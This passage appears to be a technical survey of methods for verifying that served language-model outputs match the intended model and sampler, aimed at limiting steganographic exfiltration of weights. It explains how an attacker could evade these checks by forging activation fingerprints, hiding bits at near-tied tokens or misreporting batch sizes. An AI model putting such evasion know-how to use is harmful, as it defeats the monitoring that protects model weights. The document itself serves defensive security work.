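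Some methods record a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to the logits. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server saves the largest activations from the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. It packs them into the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same model runs the served text through it in one prefill pass and compares the activations, allowing for small differences. In tests on three models, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC misses smaller changes, such as some forms of quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits), because it uses a single threshold for all models. A similar method, LOGIC, records the log probabilities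 of the 20 most likely tokens at selected positions.

A matching fingerprint shows that the text and the activations belong together, but not that the sampler chose the text. A malicious server can write any text, run the correct model over it and save a genuine fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues call a matching fingerprint a proof of "reconstructability", as opposed to authentic generation.

This weakness is minor for the customer's problem, because a company that ran a cheaper model would also have to run the advertised one to get valid fingerprints, and so would save nothing. But a thief of weights isn't trying to save computation and is willing to run the correct model. Fingerprints alone therefore don't limit how much a thief can hide in the choice of tokens, even though checking them takes about as much computation as replay.

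Activation fingerprints help check that the server ran the right model. Karvonen and colleagues designed a fingerprint that detected 4-bit quantization within 2 tokens, while replay needed up to 300. Replay reveals little at a position where the right model and the quantized one pick the same token, whereas their activations differ even there. The team recommends combining the two methods for critical uses. The developer should keep the fingerprints inside the data centre, because Ong and colleagues' fingerprints, at 8 bytes per token, would take up twice as much space as the text.

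### Tests of the output distribution

A second group of methods treats the service as a black box and tests whether its answers, taken together, look like those of a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such methods. One collects answers from both and measures how far apart the two sets are, for example by counting the positions at which they differ. The other takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, and ranks the service's answer among them by probability. If the two models are the same, every rank should occur equally often.

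An outsider can run these tests because they don't need the seed, and the first doesn't need the logits either. But they need a lot of text and can miss small changes. For example, the ranking test couldn't reliably distinguish a model quantized to 8 bits from the original, while replay could within a few thousand tokens.

Matching a statistic is also easier than matching a seed. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a degraded model's temperature until its average cross-entropy equalled that of the correct model. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token, and it determines perplexity. A detector based on cross-entropy then did little better than guessing, while replay remained accurate.

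A distribution test cannot detect the best steganographic schemes, however many answers it covers, because they produce text with the same statistics as honest text. It can catch a clumsy thief who distorts the model's word choices, but a careful one can still hide data using the full entropy of the text, which was 1.65 bits in the example with four tokens.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography provides the strongest evidence about a computation. With a zero-knowledge proof, a server can convince anyone, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an output. The checker doesn't need to be able to run the model.

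The server first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the server to one set of weights. It then expresses the computation as a very large set of equations over whole numbers and proves that its intermediate values satisfy all of them. Much of the proof shows that huge sums, such as those in matrix multiplication, have the values the server claims. The sumcheck technique reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. The server must answer a random challenge in each round, and a false claim has only a negligible chance of surviving them all.

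Such proofs have a reputation for being too slow to be practical. Ong and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. They started from zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 986 seconds for commitments and 803 seconds for the proof on Llama-2-13B, and multiplied both figures by 2,000. That gives about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proof. Rinberg and colleagues also put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

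One proof can cover a whole answer, because a single forward pass can score all its tokens, as in replay. The multiplication is instead based on a separate proof for every token. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, attribute the 803 seconds to a single pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a measured time of 388 seconds for a whole zkLLM proof.

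Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of the same name that proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. It also reports that Anthropic's FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token.

| System | Model | Seconds per token | Does the proof cover the random draw? |
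|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 0.39 | No, only a forward pass |
| Solberg's Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 | Yes, for every token |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.009 | No |

The three ran on different GPUs, and FlashProve worked on short texts of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, so the times are only roughly comparable. Xia and colleagues also list a company's own claim of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters.

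Proving still takes much more computation than replay. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary prefill. At 111 tokens per second, one GPU proves about 9.6 million tokens a day, so proving all 250 billion tokens of the reference deployment in a day would take about 26,000 GPUs. A developer could prove only a random sample, but could also do this with replay.

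Whether a proof limits hidden messages depends on what it proves. A proof that covers only the forward pass has the same gap as a fingerprint, because it holds for any text the server runs through the model. By default, FlashProve checks one token per proof against the model's most likely choice. An optional mode checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, neither mode checks the sampling, and an answer that the server cut short passes as a complete one.

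Song's own design goes further towards checking ordinary commercial services, since it tests random parts of the computation and lets the server run unmodified. But its default thresholds accept an answer even if the server replaced just under half of the tokens, and Song says the design does not try to prevent small changes to the text. If a thief could freely choose 49% of the tokens, and each carried 1.65 bits, the leak would average about 0.8 bits per token across the whole answer, enough to move 1 TB in 40 days. A developer can set stricter thresholds, but with thresholds of 10%, a proof takes about 6.6 times the resources and still lets the server replace a tenth of the tokens.

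Sable is the only one of the three systems in the table that closes the gap. Its proof covers every token the seed selects and the point at which the answer stops, so it leaves as little room as exact replay. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that publishing about 20,000 of them for a secret model would give away the weights, so a developer worried about theft would have to keep the proofs inside the data centre.

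The main advantage of a proof is that it can convince someone who doesn't have the weights. Inside the data centre this advantage disappears, because the developer has them. Song notes that replay and fingerprints work well for a verifier who holds the weights, the full prompt and the seed, but that a customer of a closed model never has all three.

Sable offers exact agreement between two machines, which ordinary replay lacks, by replacing the model with a version that computes only in whole numbers. This reduces quality somewhat. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the new version's most likely next token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test was 81.8%, down from 83.2%. The developer would also have to serve this version to customers, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

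## Why honest replays disagree, and how far this can be removed

Unlike Sable's whole-number version, ordinary language models use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Two honest machines can round differently, and if this changes which token the sampler picks, there is a benign mismatch between the served token and the prescribed one.

### Sums that depend on their order

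Without rounding, a sum is the same in any order. With rounding, the order matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The bracket in the second line should equal −65,503. But the format can store only multiples of 32 at that size, so the machine rounds the result back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

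Every logit is the result of a long chain of such sums, many with thousands of terms. A GPU computes each sum quickly by splitting it into parts, adding up the parts in parallel and combining the results. How it splits a sum depends on several things.

One reason honest replays disagree is batch size, the number of customers' requests a server processes together. Batch size changes the shape of the matrices the server multiplies. For a different shape, the software may choose a different kernel (a small GPU program for one operation) or split the same sum differently. Rinberg and colleagues call this the most common source of noise. The numbers behind a customer's answer therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

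Results also depend on the hardware. Badash and colleagues ran one four-term sum on two NVIDIA GPUs. The L40S returned 0, and the A100 returned the correct value, 0.0020. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials, and the approximations differ between chip designs. Spreading a model over several GPUs or updating the software can also change the order of addition.

Mixture-of-experts models can amplify these small differences. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If two experts have almost equal scores for a token, a rounding difference can change which one processes it, and the two may produce quite different numbers. Karvonen and colleagues note that some systems also limit how many tokens each expert accepts, so the requests in a batch can affect each other's routing.

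Most of this variation is deterministic. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) distinguishes calculations whose results change with the conditions from those whose results change even under the same conditions. The second kind comes from atomic additions, in which parts of the GPU add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found them only in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as small whole numbers. One such kernel made repeated runs of Qwen3-8B disagree, and switching to another kernel for the same weights made the runs identical.

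### How often honest tokens differ

Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts on several honest set-ups and replayed them all on a single H200 GPU running vLLM. They report that over 98% of tokens match, but the rate depends on the model and set-up.

| Set-up that wrote the answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier | 99% | 99% | 100% (rounded) |
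| Four H200s | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| One A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Four A100s | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| One H200, Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Same as the verifier, but wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

In the last row, at least three quarters of tokens match even with the wrong seed, because many positions have only one plausible token. That is the baseline for the other rows, so a match rate of 95% is much worse than it sounds.

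Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only mixture-of-experts model of the three, falls below the headline figure on two set-ups. The researchers considered its disagreement under Hugging Face's software too large to count as noise and left those runs out of their main results. Other developers might tolerate more or less disagreement, so what counts as a benign mismatch depends partly on which set-ups a developer chooses to accept.

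In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reported mismatches for four models. They used 250 real chatbot prompts per model, with answers of up to 512 tokens, a temperature of 1, and top-k and top-p filtering.

| Model | Type | Tokens mismatched | Answers with a mismatch | Mismatches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
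| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

Qwen3-32B and Llama are dense models, meaning they run every token through all their weights. They have similar mismatch rates per token, but their shares of answers with at least one mismatch are very different, mainly because Qwen3-32B's answers averaged about 447 tokens and Llama's about 209. Mismatches also cluster. If they occurred independently at each token, about 57% of Llama's answers and 99% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's would contain at least one, well above the measured shares. Variation in answer length may explain part of this gap.

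The mixture-of-experts models had three to four times the token mismatch rate of the dense ones. The researchers suspect that expert routing is the cause but say they can't prove it from four models, which also differ in family and in the kernels that run them. The servers handled one request at a time, so the figures don't include the noise from changing batch sizes, and a busy service might have a higher mismatch rate.

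Rinberg and colleagues tested a commercial service from outside by sending one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers in a prefix tree, where answers share a path until their tokens differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, 99.8% of points had a single continuation.

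They attribute much of the difference to the conditions in a large commercial service. That's plausible, but the two experiments also used different models. These shares also aren't mismatch rates, because a rare path counts as much as a common one, and a path that only one answer followed cannot fork.

### Near-ties and the cover they give

A rounding difference changes the token only if two candidates are nearly tied. In the earlier Gumbel-Max example, the second token won with a total of 0.30 and the runner-up had −0.75. A rounding difference of 0.01 can't close that gap, but it could if the runner-up had scored 0.295. With the inverse probability transform, a near-tie occurs when the random draw lands next to a boundary, for example at 0.4999 when the first token's interval ends at 0.50.

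Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues grouped positions by the gap between the two highest totals. In the group with the smallest gaps (under about 0.04), which holds only about 2% of positions, the served and prescribed tokens differed 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. In the group with the largest gaps (over about 2.2), they differed less than 0.1% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues typically found only two or three alternative tokens at positions where honest runs disagree.

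When two tokens nearly tie, the verifier cannot tell whether rounding or an attacker caused the runner-up to be output. An attacker who knows the seed can work out where these near-ties are and deviate only there, while one who doesn't know it will make some deviations where rounding is an unlikely explanation.

How much data a thief can hide in the outputs depends on which tokens the verifier accepts. Suppose it accepts either of the two leading tokens at the 2% of positions where those two are closest, and only the prescribed token everywhere else. Each of those positions can hide at most one bit, so the average is at most 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, stealing the weights in the reference deployment would take 1,600 days.

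If the verifier ignored the gaps and tolerated mismatches in up to 1.75% of tokens, the highest rate in the table, each replaced token could carry about 16 bits. That averages 0.28 bits per token across all tokens, and the choice of which positions to replace adds about 0.13. The total of 0.41 bits per token would shorten the theft to about 78 days.

The stricter rule would flag many honest tokens because some benign mismatches occur at wider gaps, especially in the mixture-of-experts models. A developer can use scores that tolerate this noise or try to remove it.

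### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests share the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a set of such kernels in 2025. In a demonstration cited by Karvonen and colleagues, the lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters without such kernels and got 80 different answers, even though the server always chose the most likely token.

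If the GPU type and software also stay fixed, the verifier can require an exact match. The developer still has to log the GPU type, the software versions, the exact weights and how the model is split across GPUs, but not the batch size.

Estimates of how much repeatable kernels slow a service differ widely. Cankaya puts the loss for Thinking Machines Lab's kernels at about 20% of throughput. A service would then need a quarter more GPUs for the same traffic, because the kernels slow every answer, whereas replay uses extra compute only for the answers it checks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims in its own technical report of April 2026 that the kernels in its V4 models add minimal overhead, with a negligible slowdown when generating tokens. If this holds up elsewhere, most of the 20% loss comes from imperfect tuning of the kernels rather than from repeatability itself.

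Cankaya considers DeepSeek-V4 a demonstration of repeatable inference with a mixture-of-experts model at frontier scale. But the kernels don't make different GPU types produce the same results, and Karvonen and colleagues expect that services with mixed hardware and custom kernels will still need statistical checks. A developer that checks its own service could keep one verifier for each GPU type. To keep the compute savings from scoring an answer in one pass, it would also need kernels that round the same way in prefill as in token-by-token generation.

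### Bit-exact replay with ordinary kernels

Cankaya's alternative is to leave the kernels alone and record the conditions under which they ran. With unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software and no special settings for repeatability, repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the conditions matched. The developer has to log five things:

1. The GPU model.
2. The exact weights, in the number format the server uses.
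3. How the model is spread over several GPUs, separately for prefill and generation.
4. The software versions and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at every step.

The list covers only the arithmetic before sampling, so the temperature, filters and seed are also needed. The first four items rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it adds only one integer per step. If the server mixes prefill and generation in one step, the log must also include each request's phase and length.

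The tests covered models from several families, including the mixture-of-experts models Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6 with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model whose runs kept disagreeing, and Cankaya traced this to atomic additions. Results matched between GPUs of the same type and between the H100 and H200, but not between an A100 and an H100. Some software updates had no effect, but moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

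The content of the other requests in a batch never mattered, only their number, so a verifier can fill the other places with anything. But the batch-size comparison that Cankaya tabulates used a dense model, and in a mixture-of-experts model the content of the other requests also determines how much work each expert does.

The method doesn't slow the service, but it makes replay less efficient. Prefill and generation round differently, so a verifier that requires every bit to match can't score an answer in one pass. It has to feed in the served tokens one step at a time at the logged batch sizes, which loses prefill's several-fold efficiency advantage. Replaying whole logged batches would at least avoid wasting work on filler.

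In a theft, the attacker controls the server that reports the batch size, and could misreport it. Suppose a near-tie between two tokens goes one way in a batch of 8 and the other way in a batch of 9. If the attacker can report either size, the verifier will accept either token, and the position can again carry a bit of stolen data. Checking whole batches would limit this, since the reported size has to fit every answer in the batch. A separate machine that the attacker doesn't control could also count the requests. Cankaya designed the method for auditors checking an AI company's claims about its computing, for example under an international agreement, and tested it on rented GPUs. Nobody has yet shown it working on a live commercial service, where batches change from one token to the next.

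### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

Bit-exact replay normally requires the same type of GPU. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, the difference between the chips completely hid the effect of batch size. Software that imitates the GPU on an ordinary processor (CPU) lets an auditor check outputs without owning the same chips.

Badash and colleagues' system, Hawkeye, does this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices, add and round. The researchers worked this out by running chosen numbers through the cores. To find which terms the chip adds together first, one test fills a group of terms with large numbers that cancel out and checks whether the final result is the same as if they had all been zero. If it is, the chip must have summed that group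 separately. Other tests reveal how many digits the chip keeps and when it rounds.

Hawkeye's tests covered three generations of NVIDIA GPUs (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace) and three number formats of 8 or 16 bits. Hawkeye matched every result, including products of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The server runs its normal kernels, and the researchers say the auditor only has to know which GPU the server used. Cankaya's work suggests that replaying a whole model requires more than knowing the GPU, because NVIDIA's software chooses among kernels that combine partial results in different orders.

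Cankaya built an emulator that also covers these choices and the rest of the model, including the approximate functions. One of these functions required a 4 GB table of the chip's output for every possible input. The emulator exactly reproduced individual blocks of Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 4 billion parameters. The feed-forward blocks matched on four GPU types, and the attention block matched on an A100, with no differences among 71 million intermediate values. Cankaya reports a match for the complete model only on the A100. The only remaining failure was on an H100 with a 100-token text, where NVIDIA's software used an undocumented kernel and 37.9% of the values in one layer differed. This failure did not occur with texts of 250 tokens or more.

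Emulation on CPUs is slow, so it suits only small samples. Cankaya estimates the computing power needed for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Checking 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens of prompt and answer, would take about three large server CPUs for the basic arithmetic. Imitating the GPU's order of addition would take at least ten times as many, or roughly 30 CPUs or more.

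For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, Cankaya estimates 275 CPUs before overhead, assuming they run at full speed. At the 60% of full speed used in the smaller estimate, it would take about 460 CPUs. The tenfold overhead would raise that to 4,600, far more than the paper's overall estimate of "tens to hundreds".

These are calculations for a model 25 times the size of the one the emulator has reproduced. The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which most frontier models are, but Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no type of operation that the emulator lacks. The emulator also doesn't cover chips from other manufacturers, although other researchers have measured how some AMD chips add and round.

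### Accepting a tolerance instead

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAO* against forcing machines to produce matching results, because they think it means giving up the chip makers' well-tuned software and redesigning many calculations by hand. DeepSeek's later claim of minimal overhead weakens this objection, though DeepSeek relied on its own set of kernels.

Their system checks individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and accepts any result within a set error limit. It uses two kinds of limit. The first is the largest rounding error that is mathematically possible. The second is based on errors measured on different GPUs and is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. The model's owner publishes short codes that fix the weights, the model's structure and the measured limits, and the server records its inputs, outputs, GPU type and kernel versions. If a checker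 disputes an answer, the two sides narrow the disagreement down to a single operation.

The team tested four models, the largest being Qwen3-8B, on four types of NVIDIA GPU. Recording the data added about 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time. The model ran in 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 16-bit numbers used in the mismatch tests above. A checker needs about as much computing power as the server. The team also simulated an attacker who shifts the model's intermediate values to change its output. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded when the check used only the mathematical limits. None succeeded with the measured limits, even when the team made them three times as loose, and no honest result failed the check.

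Like activation fingerprints, TAO is meant to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model, and it is less effective against weight theft. If the tolerance is wider than the gap between two tokens' scores, a verifier has to accept either token.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's two leading tokens were within 0.05 of each other at about 2% of positions, within 0.11 at 5%, within 0.23 at 10% and within 0.46 at 20%. The number of near-ties grows roughly in proportion to the tolerance. A verifier that accepted both tokens at every gap up to 0.46 would allow 0.2 bits per token to leak, and the theft in the reference deployment would take 160 days instead of 1,600.

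## Scoring each token and measuring how much can still leak

A verifier that tolerates rounding noise has to decide how much a served token may differ from the prescribed one. Two teams with several members in common developed scores for this, and one team used its score to calculate how much could still leak.

### The gap between the prescribed and served tokens

Karvonen and colleagues designed the simpler score, Token-DiFR (short for Token-Divergence-From-Reference), for servers that use Gumbel-Max sampling. The verifier subtracts the served token's total, z + T × g, from the prescribed token's:

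gap = (zₚ + T × gₚ) − (zₛ + T × gₛ),

where p marks the prescribed token and s the served one. If they are the same token, the gap is zero. Otherwise it is positive, because the prescribed token has the highest total.

In the earlier Gumbel-Max example, the second token had the highest total, 0.30, followed by the fourth with −0.75. Sending the fourth token would give a gap of 1.05, and sending the third, which had a total of −1.23, would give a gap of 1.53. The example used ln p instead of z, but at a temperature of 1 the two differ by the same amount for every token, so the gap doesn't change.

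The temperature multiplies the noise but doesn't change the logits. A rounding error in a logit therefore shifts the gap by the same amount at any temperature, so the developer can compare scores from answers that customers requested at different temperatures.

The gap is infinite when the verifier's top-k or top-p filter has dropped the served token. This also happens to honest tokens, because rounding can push a token just outside the filter. It affected about 0.04% of honest tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, and up to 0.12% on Qwen3-30B-A3B even when both machines ran vLLM. The team caps the score so that a few extreme gaps don't dominate an average over many tokens.

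In some tests, a well-chosen cap cut the number of tokens needed to detect a fault more than fivefold. Capping at the 99.9th percentile of honest gaps worked well for detecting quantized models, which differ slightly at many positions. Detecting rare sampling bugs required a higher cap, at the 99.999th percentile. A thief's changes to a few tokens look more like a rare bug, so a cap that suits quality control may hide some evidence of theft.

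### The fixed-seed likelihood

A gap of 0.05 could be ordinary on a noisy set-up and very unusual on a quiet one. Rinberg and colleagues account for this by asking how probable each token is under the expected noise. Their fixed-seed sampling likelihood is the probability that an honest server using the recorded seed would send token t:

L(t) = Pr(the sampler picks t, given the seed).

Without rounding noise, the prescribed token would have a likelihood of 1 and every other token 0.

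Measuring the likelihood directly would mean repeating the computation many times for every position. The researchers estimate it instead, by assuming that the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a width σ that the developer chooses. For the inverse probability transform, they centre the curve on the random draw u and measure how much of it falls within the token's part of the line, from a to b:

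L(t) = Φ((b − u) ÷ σ) − Φ((a − u) ÷ σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

In the earlier example, the first token covered the line from 0 to 0.50 and the second from 0.50 to 0.80. With σ at 0.01, the likelihoods depend on how close the draw is to the boundary at 0.50.

| Draw u | Likelihood of the first token | Likelihood of the second token |
|---|---|---|
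| 0.51 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.53 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.62 | practically 0 | practically 100% |

For Gumbel-Max, the likelihood is the chance that the served token would have the highest total after noise shifts the logits. Karvonen and colleagues give a short version that compares the served token only with the prescribed one:

L = Φ(−gap ÷ σ).

With σ at 0.1, a gap of 0.05 gives a likelihood of 31%, and a gap of 1.05 gives practically zero. With σ at 1, a gap of 1.05 gives 15%, so a developer who overestimates the noise will accept tokens that an honest server would almost never send. Rinberg and colleagues use a fuller version that compares the served token with all its leading alternatives. They simulate many noise values for the served token, calculate the chance that it scores higher than every alternative in each case, and average the results. Both papers use the name Token-DiFR, but Rinberg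 and colleagues use it for this likelihood and the other paper uses it for the gap.

Some samplers are too complicated to score with a formula, possibly including some forms of speculative decoding. For these, Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the logits, running the sampler about 1,000 times, and counting how often it picks the served token. This takes more computation and can't distinguish between very unlikely tokens, but it often performed nearly as well as the formulas.

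### From accepted tokens to a leakage bound

The verifier accepts a token if its likelihood is at least some threshold τ, so the admissible set at position i is

Aᵢ = all tokens t with L(t) ≥ τ.

An attacker who wants to avoid a flag has to choose among its |Aᵢ| tokens, which conveys at most log₂|Aᵢ| bits. Over an answer of n tokens, the limits add up:

leakage ≤ log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|Aₙ|.

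With a threshold of 1%, the draw of 0.51 in the table leaves two admissible tokens, so the position can carry 1 bit. The draws of 0.53 and 0.62 leave only one, so those positions carry nothing. Suppose an answer of 500 tokens has 480 positions with one admissible token, 18 with two and 2 with four. The answer can carry at most 18 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 22 bits, or 0.044 bits per token. At that rate, the theft in the reference deployment would take about 730 days.

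The amount of noise largely determines the bound. At a threshold of 1% and a σ of 0.01, the verifier accepts two tokens whenever the draw lands within about 0.023 of a boundary. The four-token example has three boundaries, so this happens about 14% of the time. The position can therefore carry at most 0.14 bits on average, compared with 1.65 bits without replay. If the noise were ten times smaller, the developer could reduce σ to match, and the bound would drop to 0.014 bits.

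The bound holds for any method of hiding data, even if the attacker is seed-aware and knows the weights and all the probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller. But the size of each set depends on the prompt, which the accomplice chooses, so an average over ordinary answers may underestimate how much could leak during a theft.

### Choosing the threshold

A developer can set the threshold τ by scoring honest answers. If 1% of honest tokens score below τ, the token false-positive rate is 1%. Lowering τ flags fewer honest tokens but enlarges the admissible sets.

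Rinberg and colleagues give a rough example in which a token false-positive rate of 0.1% might limit the leak to less than 1 bit per token, compared with about 16 bits for a free choice from the vocabulary. Natural text with 1 bit of entropy per token would leak at that rate even without replay, so a threshold this loose would add little protection.

A flaw in the score makes it hard to lower the threshold further. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens got the worst possible likelihood, the same as a large number of very unlikely tokens. The verifier can't accept these honest tokens on likelihood alone without also accepting all the tokens tied with them, which would let an attacker choose from most of the vocabulary.

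### Safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens

A second measurement, the token's logit rank, solves this problem. The verifier sorts the vocabulary by raw logit, before applying the temperature, filters or random noise, and records the served token's position. Honest servers mostly send tokens from the top 16 or so, including many that get a poor likelihood score. The verifier combines the likelihood score with a rank cutoff R to divide tokens into three classes.

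| Class | Likelihood | Logit rank | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | At least τ | Any | log₂ of the admissible set's size |
| Suspicious | Below τ | Within the top R | log₂ R bits |
| Dangerous | Below τ | Outside the top R | log₂ of the vocabulary's size |

Suppose R is 8 and a served token fails the likelihood test. If it has the fifth-highest logit, it is suspicious and can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it ranks 40,000th, it is dangerous and can carry up to the full 16 or 17 bits.

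For any threshold, the new rule does at least as well as the likelihood test. It moves some flagged tokens from a class that allows 16 or 17 bits into one that allows 3, and it counts only dangerous tokens as false positives. In tests, cutoffs of 1, 4 and 8 consistently gave a better trade-off than no cutoff. A cutoff of 1 gives the tightest limit because only the top-ranked token can then be suspicious, and that token carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. However, this cutoff may class more honest tokens as dangerous.

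The 3-bit limit applies to each suspicious token and doesn't restrict how many an attacker sends. If the developer ignored these tokens, a thief could send one at nearly every position and take the weights in about 11 days. The developer therefore has to track how often suspicious tokens occur across many answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this kind of problem with alarms for continuous monitoring.

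### The experiment

Rinberg and colleagues tested the rule on 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four open models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters: two dense Llama models (3.2 3B and 3.1 8B) and two mixture-of-experts models (Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B). All four ran on vLLM with a fixed seed, a temperature of 1, top-k of 50 and top-p of 0.95.

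The researchers replayed the honest answers with many combinations of threshold and noise width (σ from 0.001 to 1). For each combination, they calculated the token false-positive rate, which is the share of honest tokens classed as suspicious, and an upper bound on the information an attacker could send. They did not run an attack, because the bound covers every attack that stays within the accepted tokens. Their main results use a rank cutoff of 8 and include only settings with a false-positive rate below 0.5%.

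On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rule limited extractable information to less than 0.5%. Smaller models tended to allow slightly more at the same false-positive rate. The paper attributes this to the lower entropy of their output, which is puzzling because lower entropy should normally mean fewer near-ties.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of less than 10⁻² (1%) for the main result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). If the developer checked every token in the reference deployment, up to 2.5 billion honest tokens a day would be classed as dangerous at the 1% rate, and about 25 million at the 0.01% rate. If errors were independent, about 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain a token wrongly classed as dangerous at the 1% rate, and about 5% at the 0.01% rate.

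The lower rate fits the paper's formula better. The formula counts each dangerous token as leaking the full capacity of the vocabulary. If 1% of tokens were dangerous, they alone would leak 1% of that capacity, twice the reported limit. At 0.01%, they would add almost nothing. But the sample is small for measuring such a low rate, because 0.01% of at most 250,000 tokens per model is about 25 tokens, and benign mismatches tend to cluster in the same answers.

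### What the 0.5% is a percentage of

The paper describes the result as a slowdown of at least 200-fold. How long a real theft would take depends on how fast the thief could have extracted the weights without replay.

The paper's baseline is a free choice from the whole vocabulary, which it estimates at about 16 bits per token. Qwen3's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so a more precise figure is about 17.2 bits, and 0.5% of that is 0.086 bits per token. At that rate, the theft in the reference deployment would take about 370 days (32 ÷ 0.086).

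The paper converts the 0.5% into time in two ways. In the introduction, the time needed for a theft rises from about one day to more than 200 days, for a deployment of the same size. This estimate treats the 0.5% as a share of all outgoing bytes, as though the thief could otherwise replace the text with raw weights. In the discussion section, the time rises from two days to over a year. This estimate matches the vocabulary baseline, because sending gibberish at 16 bits per token takes two days.

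Neither starting point is realistic if a perplexity filter already forces the thief to send natural text, whose entropy then sets the limit. Karvonen and colleagues measured Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same sampling settings but different prompts. The average surprise of its honest tokens, which estimates the entropy, was 0.27. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but if it is e, as is usual in machine-learning software, this is about 0.39 bits per token.

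The table compares several thieves with one held to 0.086 bits per token.

| What the thief could send without replay | Bits per token | Days without replay | Slowdown from replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | 32 | 1 | 370-fold |
| Any token in Qwen3's vocabulary | 17.2 | 2 | 200-fold |
| Natural text, at a base model's opening entropy | 3.6 | 9 | 42-fold |
| Natural text with one bit of entropy per token | 1 | 32 | 12-fold |
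| Qwen3-30B-A3B's ordinary chat answers | 0.39 | 82 | 4.5-fold |
| Natural text, at a strongly aligned model's opening entropy | 0.26 | 122 | 3-fold |

If a thief hides data skilfully in ordinary chat answers, replay slows the theft about 4.5-fold, from under three months to about a year. If the 0.27 was already in bits, the slowdown is only about threefold. If an accomplice asks for more open-ended text, replay has more randomness to remove, but that text probably also has more near-ties, so the leak under replay could exceed 0.086 bits too. Nobody has measured both rates on prompts that an attacker chose.

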